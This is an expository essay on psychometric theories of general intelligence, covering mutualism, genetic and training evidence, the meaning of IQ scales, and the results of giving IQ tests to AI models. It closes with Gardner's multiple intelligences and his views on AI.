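Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism* in 2006. It needs neither a common cause nor shared parts. They took the idea from ecology, where populations of different species can help each other grow. A larger vocabulary may help a child break a reasoning problem into steps, and better reasoning may help her work out what new words mean. van der Maas and colleagues give the growth equation as:

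$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,\frac{x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which ability *i* grows, and *x*ᵢ is its current level. The first term on the right is the growth the ability would have without the others. This growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as the ability approaches its limit, *K*ᵢ, which depends on the person's genes and environment. The constant *a*ᵢ controls how fast this happens. The second term adds the growth due to every other ability, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* boosts ability *i*.

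Growth stops when the whole right-hand side is zero, which happens when:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. This makes the abilities correlate even if the limits are independent, because a person with a high limit for vocabulary will also reason better. If there were only two abilities, with equally variable limits, each would have to contribute about 27 percent of its level to the other to produce a correlation of 0.5. If ten abilities help one another equally, each needs to contribute only 7.5 percent to each of the others. Some links can even be negative, provided that most are positive. With equal links, the correlations are exactly those of a single factor with equal loadings, so factor analysis can't distinguish mutualism from a common cause either.

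Researchers sympathetic to mutualism or process overlap theory often analyse test scores as a network instead. They link two tests directly if their scores still correlate after controlling for all the other tests. In *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) report that Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues found that networks fit intelligence data better than a hierarchy with *g* at the top. The better fit is weak evidence, because Kan also argued that such hierarchies are special cases of networks, and the more flexible model has an advantage in fitting the same scores.

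Evidence about development is more informative. If mutualism is right, abilities should become more closely correlated as children grow up. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argued that *g* is stable from about the age of three, although van der Maas and Kan dispute his reasoning. Kievit, Hofman and Nation concede in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019) that some studies find stronger correlations with age and others don't. Mutualism also predicts that a head start in one ability will speed up the growth of others.

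### Do vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow?

Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known test of that prediction, reported in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*. They gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a set of abstract puzzles with a missing piece. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took the tests again. The researchers compared three models of how the scores had changed. In the first, a growing *g* raised both abilities. In the second, based on a theory of Raymond Cattell's, people used their reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning drove vocabulary but not the reverse. In the third, the mutualism model, each ability drove the other.

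By the measure the researchers used, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three. Among people with the same reasoning score at the start, those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and the same was true with the two abilities swapped. The effects were small, accounting for about 4 percent of the differences in reasoning gains and 2 percent of those in vocabulary gains.

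Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues object to the comparison between people with the same starting score in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (2023). Suppose two students get the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities correlate, she is probably the better reasoner and scored below her usual level. Her next score will probably rise towards that level, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*. Her vocabulary will then seem to have predicted an improvement, although her reasoning hasn't changed.

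Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the original data in two ways. First, they ran the analysis backwards in time. If a large vocabulary speeds up the growth of reasoning, the effect should then turn negative. It stayed positive, but was weak and not statistically significant. Second, they stopped holding the starting score constant. The effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains fell from 0.20 to -0.02, and the effect of reasoning on vocabulary gains nearly vanished too. On the whole, people with larger vocabularies had not gained more in reasoning. They had started with higher reasoning scores, and high scorers tended to gain less.

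I find this a serious objection, but the second reanalysis has a weakness of its own.

The average score on the reasoning puzzles was already 29 in the first round, and nobody scored above 35, so the best reasoners had little room to improve. This could hide a benefit to their reasoning from their vocabularies. The reanalysis also removes evidence for mutualism without adding any for *g*.

The 2019 study by Kievit and colleagues repeated the test on 227 children, measured at about ages six, seven and eight. The effects were larger than in the older group, as the researchers had predicted before they received the data. Vocabulary predicted reasoning gains at 0.33 and 0.45, and reasoning predicted vocabulary gains at 0.22 and 0.28. The researchers also simulated 1,000 datasets in which a growing *g* was the true cause, and their method correctly selected the *g* model in 999 of them. Finally,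 they related each child's starting level in one ability to the other ability's rate of growth, without controlling for its starting level. The effects remained strong, so Sorjonen's objection is weaker against them. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022) found similar effects between the ages of 7 and 13, in children with and without language disorders, but it used the kind of model that Sorjonen and colleagues criticise.

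The argument has continued in 2026. Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, reinforce each other. In August, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* used simulated reanalyses to argue that Ren's data don't settle the matter. *Beyond Structure and Change* (October 2026) criticises all the simple theories. It concludes that *g* is a very good description of the abilities children have attained, but doesn't by itself organise change within each child. The links between abilities varied with age and from child to child, whereas the original mutualism equation treats them as fixed. Attention and executive control weren't the main constraint at every age; at some ages, higher-order reasoning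 was.

### Evidence from DNA

If *g* is a real property of the brain, the DNA variants that influence it should affect many abilities at once. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for such variants in the UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. They used seven tests, each with results from between 11,263 and 331,679 people. Two tests have a positive *genetic correlation* if the variants associated with higher scores on one tend to be associated with higher scores on the other. The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, compared with an average correlation of 0.23 between the test scores themselves.

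A single genetic factor accounted for 58 percent of the genetic variance. The figure was 95 percent for a test of executive function but only 9 percent for reaction time, which is another reason to doubt that *g* is raw speed. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) added five tests of reading and language, which other researchers had given to children and young adults, and the factor's share fell to 47 percent. These are percentages of a small quantity, because the genetic variants in that analysis explained only about 16 percent of the variance in scores on the average test.

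One genetic factor isn't always enough to explain the correlations between tests. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) found that a single factor fitted 12 UK Biobank tests poorly, scoring 0.71 on a standard index where 1 is a perfect fit, while three correlated factors fitted well, scoring 0.96. Correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as Thurstone found, but a general factor alone can't account for them.

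None of this evidence identifies the mechanism, because all four theories allow for genetic variants with broad effects. A variant might improve some property of the whole brain. It might improve one of Thomson's elements, and so performance on every test that uses that element. It might improve an executive process that most tests need. Under mutualism, a variant that raised only the limit for vocabulary would also become associated with reasoning, because vocabulary helps reasoning grow.

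Individual genetic variants could in principle distinguish the theories, because a variant that acts through a common cause should affect each test in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions of DNA associated with the genetic general factor, and only three of them clearly departed from this pattern. This somewhat favours a common cause, but small departures are hard to detect, and another 21 regions departed from the pattern and were not significantly associated with the general factor.

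### Does training one ability improve others?

Training should be a better way to test these explanations, because it changes one ability without changing genes. If *g* is a common cause, practice at one task will improve other tasks only if it changes *g* itself. Sampling theory predicts more transfer. If two tests each use half the elements, training that improved every element used in one test would improve scores on the other by half as much. Process overlap theory predicts that training an executive process will help with many tasks, while vocabulary training will mostly help with verbal ones.

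Transfer between abilities during development is often weak and limited to related abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge this, even though strong transfer would have been excellent evidence for mutualism. They reply that their theory needs only weak links. In the example with ten abilities that correlate at 0.5, a lasting one-point improvement in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by only about 0.19 points. A study would need many participants and a long follow-up to detect that.

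Weak transfer is therefore a bigger problem for Thomson's theory than for mutualism. His supporters would have to say that practice mostly teaches test-specific tricks and leaves the shared elements unchanged. That may be true, but it makes the elements harder to find. A complete absence of transfer would count against mutualism, but not against a common cause that practice can't change.

### Predictions for a machine that learns

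The same four theories make different predictions about an artificial learner, and its builders could test those predictions more directly than psychologists can. They could train many copies, change one thing in some of them and see which abilities improved.

If the machine's abilities had a single cause, perhaps the size of the system, increasing it would improve every skill, and skills with higher loadings would improve more. Extra practice at chemistry that didn't change this underlying cause would improve only chemistry.

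If tasks drew on a pool of shared parts, practice at chemistry would also improve any other task that used the same parts. The builders could estimate the benefit if they knew how much the tasks overlapped. But the whole pool would not necessarily improve together. The machine might become superhuman at tasks that relied on its best parts and remain poor at the rest.

A bottleneck would make progress sudden. A machine might know more chemistry, law and engineering than any human and still fail at long projects in all three because it lost track of what it was doing. Fixing that weakness would improve all three at once. In the earlier example, if the executive part's chance of success rises from 40 to 95 percent, the overall success rate rises from 38 to 90 percent. After that, even perfect executive processes would add only five points, and further progress would have to come from better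 knowledge.

If a machine's skills helped one another develop, the benefit of practising one would depend on what else the machine was learning. Practice at programming might improve its reasoning, which might then help with law. This help would arrive only while the other skills were still developing, so two machines with the same total practice could end up with different abilities if they practised in a different order and stopped early. The strength of the links between skills would also matter greatly. In the growth equation, ten equal abilities with links of 7.5 percent level off at about three times what each would reach alone, but with links above about 11 percent they grow without limit. The equation leaves out other possible constraints, such as a shortage of data or computing power.

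## What an IQ scale can say about minds above the human range

Discussions of superhuman AI sometimes give a future machine an IQ, such as 200 or 1,000. IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and it used to be a real quotient. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) traces it to William Stern, who in 1912 divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. Multiplied by 100, this gave 125 to an eight-year-old who did as well as the average ten-year-old. The method makes no sense for adults, because the average person of 60 doesn't do twice as well as the average person of 30. Modern tests keep the name and the average of 100, but the formula is different:

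$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{population mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average for a person's age, and 130 is two. Test publishers usually fit the scores to a bell curve, so a person gets 130 by doing better than about 97.7 percent of the *norm sample*, the people whose results set the scale. An IQ is therefore a person's rank relative to that sample, converted into a distance from the average.

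The IQ scale has no true zero point, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning. An IQ of 0 would be 6.67 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence. An IQ of 140 is numerically double an IQ of 70, but the same two people would score 767 and 300 if publishers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average. If scores followed an exact bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would reach it, and only about 8 billion people are alive. If all of them took the test, the top scorer would get about 195. A score of 200 is defined by its rarity, so we can't infer from it what someone that rare could do.

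Intelligence tests have no equivalent of the centimetre, a unit that measures height regardless of how rare that height is. If men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, a height as rare as an IQ of 200 would be about 222 centimetres. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 272 centimetres, almost 14 standard deviations above average, because of an overactive pituitary gland. The bell curve makes such a man practically impossible, so it is a poor guide to extremes even for humans. A giraffe five metres tall would be 46 standard deviations above the average man. That figure is useless as a measure of rarity, but we still know how tall the giraffe is because we can measure it in centimetres.

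### Differences between people and causes within a person

Factor analysis of many people's test scores may identify a source of the differences between them, but it doesn't describe how any one of them arrives at an answer. For this reason, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the general factor can't support the claim that Einstein could never have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence.

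Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but general intelligence is not a further step in it. They think that saying Einstein would have failed with a fruit fly's intelligence only means that humans do better than fruit flies, which is again a comparison between individuals.

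Their argument allows that some differences between people also act as causes within one person. Height does, since Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. Two people with the same IQ may fail the same puzzle for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he can't imagine it rotated. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, each person's scores varied over time with a different factor structure, which had one factor for some people and several for others. A model with one or two factors still fitted the differences between people very well.

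The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a factor causes anything, it must do so within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits him with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Weinberger is right that something inside people has to produce their scores, and the 2003 paper agrees, but it need not be the same thing in everyone. The 2003 paper leaves open whether a single mechanism exists, but claims that even a thousand successful factor analyses of differences between people couldn't establish one. The builders of a machine therefore can't infer from *g* that there is a single component they could enlarge to make it more intelligent.

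### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The general factor doesn't describe all people equally well either. In 1927 Spearman proposed that abilities correlate less strongly among more able people, which psychologists call his *law of diminishing returns*. He had found lower correlations among other children than among children with special educational needs (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025, *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*).

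Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that the correlations between tests and the tests' loadings on *g* fell as ability rose. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants, and most of the results supported the law. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, found the effect at all ages among 4,129 people who took German versions of the Wechsler tests, the most widely used intelligence tests. The effect was particularly large in young adults.

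A study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren gives an idea of how much weaker the correlations between tests are among high scorers. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test and then examined seven other tests. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association* reports that the first principal component captured 43.6 percent of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers. If all the correlations within each group were equal, they would be about 0.34 for the low scorers and 0.26 for the high scorers.

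Process overlap theory offers an explanation. Once a person's executive processes are strong enough not to limit her performance, her results depend more on what she has learned and practised, which differs from one field to another.

Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, are more cautious. They note that only a little more than half of the studies in Blum and Holling's meta-analysis directly confirmed the law. They also simulated test scores without diminishing returns, once with a test that had more easy questions than hard ones and once with a sample skewed towards more able people. A standard statistical method couldn't clearly distinguish these data from a simulation in which the law was true. The evidence still favours the law on average, but a small effect in a single study may come from the test's scale.

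The law weakens any extrapolation from one ability to another. If someone scores three standard deviations above her group's average on one test, and the correlation with another test is 0.34, the best guess is that she is 1.0 standard deviations above average on the other. With a correlation of 0.26, the guess falls to 0.8. If correlations kept falling above the human range, we could infer even less from superhuman performance at one task about performance at the rest. Nobody can check this, because there is no group of people with IQs of 200 to test. The law also sets no limit on the abilities, which could all keep rising while the correlations between them shrank.

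### What higher scores predict

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, which was long the standard figure. Paul Sackett and colleagues cut it to 0.31 in 2022. The share of the variance in performance that ability accounts for is the square of the correlation, so it fell from 26 percent to about 10 percent.

The dispute is about *range restriction*. Employers tend to hire people with higher scores, so employees differ less in ability than the whole population does, which lowers the correlation. Researchers correct for this by estimating what the correlation would be if everyone had the job. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says that earlier meta-analyses made this correction wrongly. They took estimates of range restriction from studies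 that tested applicants before hiring and applied them to studies that tested existing employees. Sackett and colleagues thought the restriction in studies of existing employees was usually minor, so they left the correction out.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that the data do show the restriction. Most of the studies behind the new estimate used a US Employment Service test battery, whose manual gives the spread of scores in each sample. Hunter had used those figures to calculate that employees' scores varied only 67 percent as much as those of the working population. With that ratio, the simplest correction formula would raise the estimate from 0.31 to about 0.44. Job applicants' scores also vary about 10 percent less than the general population's, and allowing for that gives about 0.40. Ones and Viswesvaran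 prefer a more elaborate correction, but even these rough figures show how much the estimate depends on the ratio of the two spreads.

Sackett and colleagues answered other critics in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*. They support correction when researchers have the necessary information, but say that the original studies often don't report how employers selected their staff. This is a good reason for caution in general, but a weaker one for the Employment Service data, because the manual reports the spread of scores.

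*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an even lower correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after them. Ones and Viswesvaran had criticised an early version of this analysis for leaving most of its studies uncorrected for range restriction, and they suspected that recent research overrepresents studies promoting alternatives to ability tests. The two sides still disagree. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues including Ones and Viswesvaran, defends the continued use of such tests in hiring and admissions.

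Differences in ability also matter among the very able. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, followed American children who had scored in the top 1 percent on a university entrance test at about 13. Decades later, the top quarter of this group had earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter. Those who were relatively better at mathematics tended towards science and engineering, while those relatively better with words tended towards the humanities.

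These studies are evidence that ability helps people do their jobs and make discoveries, but they are poor evidence about power, because neither a supervisor's rating nor a patent measures control over other people. They also compare humans only with other humans, who all need sleep and can't copy themselves. A correlation within the human range, whether 0.2 or 0.5, doesn't show how useful a much larger advantage would be.

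### Yudkowsky's comparison between species

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, thinks the differences among humans are the wrong evidence for judging how much power intelligence gives. In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with an IQ of 120, and conclude that intelligence has little to do with power. He replies that no chimpanzee is a professor or a billionaire, and that the billionaire's social skills also come from his brain. He argues that on a scale of all possible minds, the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point, and a machine could be far beyond both.

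This argument doesn't depend on *g*. Nearly all humans learn a language, and no chimpanzee learns one as a human child does. Because people hardly differ in whether they have language, having it contributes almost nothing to the correlations between their test scores. *g* may therefore leave out much of what separates humans from chimpanzees. Even if *g* were only a by-product of overlapping processes, humans would still be far more capable than chimpanzees.

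The argument holds only if human dominance comes from human minds and machines could gain a similar advantage. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of that dominance to culture accumulated over generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. This weakens the inference that one brilliant machine would gain great power, but it is less of an objection when there are many machines that can learn from humans and from each other.

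Yudkowsky's scale of minds assumes more than his argument requires. In experiments in Kyoto, a young chimpanzee did better than university students at remembering where numerals had briefly appeared on a screen, although the students had practised less. Humans dominate chimpanzees without being better at everything. A machine could likewise have a decisive advantage over humans in planning, engineering and persuasion without being better at everything, and those three abilities wouldn't need a common source.

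### IQ tests given to AI models

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave most of the Wechsler adult test to six AI models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning, which includes picture puzzles. The average of the three is 116, the score of a fairly bright human. But hardly any human has scores this uneven, so the average would be a bad guide to what the model could do.

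It also matters whether the questions are given as text or pictures. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* cites 2023 research in which a model that received patterns as text did very well on the type of problem in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used pictures in a similar test, five of their six models scored at the very bottom of the scale.

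Because the models were already at the top of the human scale on some tests, the researchers wrote new ones with much harder questions. These are some of the results for three of Google's Gemini models, as percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
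| Abstract patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Missing parts of pictures | 53 | 63 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias towards language. Their newest results are hard to reconcile with this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on the two kinds of algebra puzzle. It was still weaker on the other two visual tests but had improved greatly on both.

The new tests use AI models as the reference group instead of humans. This avoids the human ceiling, but a score then describes a model's position among other models, and the researchers say the tests will need new norms as models improve. The right population is also unclear. A country's adults are a natural group to sample from, but a company can change the average for AI models by releasing ten versions of one model.

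Even with human norms, a test may measure something different in a machine. In the Wechsler digit span test, people hear up to nine digits and must remember them. A language model has the whole list in its input while it answers, so a perfect score is little evidence of anything like human working memory. Comparing scores between groups requires *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of a trait should get the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for tests designed specifically for AI, explains how to check for it. Researchers fit the same factor model to data from humans and AI models, then compare the loadings and other parameters. If these differ, the scores don't have the same meaning in both groups. The paper's example, a personality test, fails this check.

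The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions accurately, apply the scoring rules and even adjust their answers to reach a target score. The questionnaires were not IQ tests, but well-known IQ questions may have leaked into training data in the same way. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination raises models' scores but usually doesn't change their order. The models' IQs can therefore be too high, since the people in the norm sample had not studied the answers, even when the ranking of the models is roughly right.

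## Gardner's multiple intelligences and Sternberg's three abilities

The psychologists Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg, the best-known critics of the general factor, *g*, object mainly to what their field chooses to test. They think IQ tests measure the skills people need at school, and that *g* is little guide to the rest of human ability. Gardner, at Harvard, divides the mind into eight intelligences, and Sternberg, at Cornell, divides intelligence into three abilities. If either is right, a machine could beat every human on IQ tests and still lack much of human intelligence.

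### Gardner's definition and his eight signs

In the 1970s and 1980s Gardner worked with brain-damaged patients at a veterans' hospital in Boston, where he saw that a stroke could destroy one ability and leave others intact. This shaped his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*. He later defined an intelligence as a "biopsychological potential to process information" that people can use, in the right cultural setting, to solve problems or create products their culture values (quoted in Willingham's *Reframing the Mind*). Most psychologists limit intelligence to thinking, but Gardner includes control of the body and the understanding of people. He also distinguishes intelligences from skills. A woman with great potential for controlling her body may become a dancer or a surgeon, or neither if nobody teaches her.

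Gardner originally listed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). In the 1990s he added naturalist intelligence, the ability to tell apart kinds of plants, animals and weather. He thinks that everyone has all eight, except after severe brain damage, and that no two people have quite the same profile of strengths. He doesn't claim that everyone is gifted at something.

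Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter they wrote with Gardner, list the eight signs he looks for in an intelligence. An ability needs to show most of them. Here is how they apply to music:

| Sign | Evidence for musical ability |
|---|---|
| It can exist or disappear in isolation | Some people lose the ability to recognise music after brain damage but keep other abilities, and some prodigies are exceptional only at music |
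| It has its own basis in the brain | Parts of the auditory cortex respond much more strongly to music than to speech |
| It develops along its own path | Perfect pitch is much easier to acquire in early childhood than later |
| It has an evolutionary history | Birds and humpback whales produce complex songs |
| Symbols can capture it | Musicians write music down in notation |
| Mental tests support it | In some studies, music scores are nearly unrelated to general ability |
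| Experiments can separate it from other abilities | Hearing extra tones makes people forget a tone, but hearing spoken numbers hardly does |
| It has core mental operations | Listeners process pitch, rhythm and timbre |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura write in *Who Owns Intelligence?* (2024) that birds and whales presumably sing to communicate, so the ability behind their songs may be closer to linguistic intelligence. The experiment with tones, which the psychologist Diana Deutsch published in 1970, separates short-term memory for pitch from memory for spoken numbers, a much narrower result than separating musical ability from everything else. Davis and colleagues think music probably includes several abilities, for rhythm, harmony, melody and timbre, rather than one.

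Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, objects that almost anything would count as an intelligence under Gardner's signs. Humour and memory would qualify, he argues, because brain damage can affect either one alone, each develops in its own way, and some people are exceptional at one and ordinary at everything else. Davis and colleagues reply that humour combines two existing intelligences, since comedians play with logic and read their audience. They divide memory by content, because people can lose their memory for words and keep their memory for music. But the same reasoning might shorten Gardner's own list, since naturalist intelligence, for instance, could be logical classification applied to plants and animals.

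Willingham also gives an example of the problem with using brain damage to identify separate intelligences. Suppose mathematical reasoning uses five mental processes, A to E, and spatial reasoning uses B to F. A stroke that destroyed only A would impair mathematical reasoning and leave spatial reasoning intact, so by Gardner's signs they would look like separate intelligences, even though they share four of their five processes. If those processes vary independently and add up, as in Thomson's sampling theory, the two abilities will correlate at 4/5, or 0.8, among healthy people. Brain damage can therefore impair one ability and spare another even when the two are correlated in the population.

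### Do the eight intelligences correlate?

*Beyond g*, a study by Beth Visser later published with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, is the most direct test of whether Gardner's eight intelligences are independent. Visser gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence and a separate test of general cognitive ability. If the intelligences were independent, scores for one should have been only weakly related to scores for the others. Instead, all the purely cognitive tests correlated with general ability, and factor analysis produced a large general factor. The highest loadings were for a test of mathematical reasoning and a classification test that Visser had chosen to measure naturalist intelligence.

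Part of Gardner's theory did better. The musical tests, the bodily tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests had no significant correlation with general ability. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant, so there may still be a weak relationship. Spearman found that schoolchildren who did better in class also tended to be better at telling tones apart. But even a correlation of 0.14 would be far below the usual figure for two mental tests, and IQ would be nearly useless for predicting how well someone sings or dances.

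Davis and colleagues respond that Visser used standard psychometric tests, whereas Gardner wants to observe people using their intelligences in meaningful activities. Gardner's team designed Project Spectrum, a preschool assessment, on this principle. Children explore a classroom full of materials while adults record what each child is good at. Davis and colleagues contrast its results with Visser's.

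The early Spectrum studies are too weak to support that claim, as Lubinski and Benbow (1995) show in *An Opportunity for Empiricism*, a hostile review of one of Gardner's books. In one study, 20 children did ten of the activities. Gardner concluded that the activities measured largely separate abilities, because only one pair of scores was significantly correlated. With so few children and his strict threshold, a correlation had to reach about 0.56 to count as significant. The average correlation of 0.41 that Erceg and colleagues found among their 62 tasks would not have counted.

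The definition of a strength was also generous, requiring only a score at least one standard deviation above average. If ten areas were unrelated and scores followed a bell curve, about 82 percent of children would be strong in at least one. Lubinski and Benbow add that unreliable measures make such a result more likely, because random error weakens the correlations between scores. Gardner answered that these were rough classroom assessments, which he had reported only to show that they could be done and that the results were consistent with his theory.

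Larger studies using his tasks have had more mixed results. In 2010, Juan Luis Castejón and colleagues analysed Spectrum scores from Spanish schoolchildren and concluded that the intelligences were not fully independent, but that one general factor couldn't account for them either. This is roughly what one would expect from the standard hierarchy, in which broad abilities overlap but are not identical.

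### Waterhouse's critique and the reply

In 2006 the psychologist Lynn Waterhouse argued in *Educational Psychologist* that two decades of research had produced no evidence to validate Gardner's theory, and that teachers shouldn't rely on it. In her view, neuroscience suggested that brain pathways serve many kinds of task, rather than each intelligence having a separate processor.

Gardner and Seana Moran replied in the same journal that Gardner had derived the intelligences from hundreds of studies in psychology, neuroscience, anthropology and other fields. Davis and colleagues repeat this answer. They write that, as with evolution and plate tectonics, no single experiment could prove or disprove the theory, and that such theories gain or lose credibility as findings accumulate.

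Gardner is right that his theory has an empirical basis, but the evidence used to build a theory is a poor test of it. Geologists accepted plate tectonics because it also made predictions that could have failed. If new sea floor forms at ocean ridges and spreads outwards, the rock on both sides should carry matching magnetic stripes, and surveys found them. Multiple-intelligences theory similarly predicts that people's abilities in different areas should be largely independent, but Visser's results contradict this for the cognitive intelligences.

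### What would count against the theory

Gardner's statements about whether his theory can be tested are hard to reconcile. In *Multiple Intelligences in 2026*, an interview with a visiting scholar, he says that nobody can prove the theory right or wrong by an experiment "or even a sheaf of experiments". Later in the interview, he says he might combine musical and spatial abilities into one intelligence if he became convinced that they were highly correlated. He would also be prepared to revise the theory if convinced that a central mechanism routinely combines the intelligences.

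Perhaps Gardner means that evidence of all kinds can still change his mind, though no single body of experiments is decisive. In that case he needs to say how highly two intelligences must correlate before he would merge them. Given Visser's results, mathematical reasoning and the classification of objects look like candidates, but he hasn't merged them.

Gardner also says that any informed psychometrician will concede that linguistic, logical and spatial abilities are separate, and that strength in one doesn't predict strength or weakness in the others. Psychometricians do distinguish these abilities, but the claim about prediction is easy to test, and for more than a century they have found that strength in one predicts strength in the others. Although the prediction is much better than a guess, it is often wrong for individuals, which is why most people can think of a brilliant mathematician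 who writes badly.

Davis and colleagues propose another test. Each intelligence probably contains narrower ones, and these should correlate more with each other than with the parts of other intelligences. Human data would often meet this condition, but so would data with a general factor, as in the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests. Meeting it can therefore show that abilities form groups, which hardly anybody denies, but not that the groups are independent.

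Gardner makes his theory harder to test by classifying general abilities as parts of his separate intelligences. The neuroscientist Miriam Hauptman and colleagues describe brain circuits for reasoning that work across many kinds of content. Critics might see these circuits as the basis of IQ, but Gardner (2025), in *Multiple Intelligences*, counts them as logical-mathematical intelligence. He and Moran had earlier treated executive functions, such as planning and self-control, as part of intrapersonal intelligence, although process overlap theory uses much the same functions to explain *g*. If he assigns every general ability that researchers discover to one of his eight intelligences, no such discovery can count against the claim that there are eight.

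This relabelling can be tested. If the reasoning circuits belong only to logical-mathematical intelligence, people with better circuits should have no advantage in, say, understanding others, unless the task requires logic. Visser and her colleagues classed interpersonal intelligence among the cognitive abilities and found that these abilities were strongly related to *g*. Gardner could reply that the interpersonal tests required logic, but he would then need a test that doesn't. He has said he wouldn't take a paper-and-pencil test of interpersonal intelligence seriously.

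A weaker theory survives, in which people have several distinguishable abilities and some of them, especially musical and bodily ones, correlate only weakly with *g*. Willingham points out that earlier psychologists knew about these abilities and called them talents. Gardner agrees that the word "intelligence" mattered, and says that if he had written about multiple talents, even his critics would have accepted the idea and dropped the subject. Calling an ability an intelligence matters in schools, where it makes the ability sound like something to teach, but it doesn't change what a machine with that ability could do.

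### Gardner's view of AI

Gardner, the best-known advocate of multiple intelligences, went through the list with his co-authors in 2024 and concluded that AI shows, or could show, most of them. They had no doubt that language models showed high linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. They thought suitable AI systems could also show musical intelligence, by composing credible pieces in a distinctive style, and spatial intelligence, by playing Go or finding their way through complex terrain. They counted robots that handle objects as evidence of bodily intelligence, and programs that sort animals or products into categories as evidence of naturalist intelligence.

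Gardner and colleagues were more cautious about whether computers can understand people. Programs can already negotiate, sell and conduct something like therapy, which in a human would show interpersonal intelligence. But they suggested that attributing intrapersonal intelligence, or self-understanding, to such a program might be a "category error", because it has no felt experience to reflect on. Even so, they expected computers eventually to show the full range of human, animal and plant intelligences, and perhaps others that humans can't imagine.

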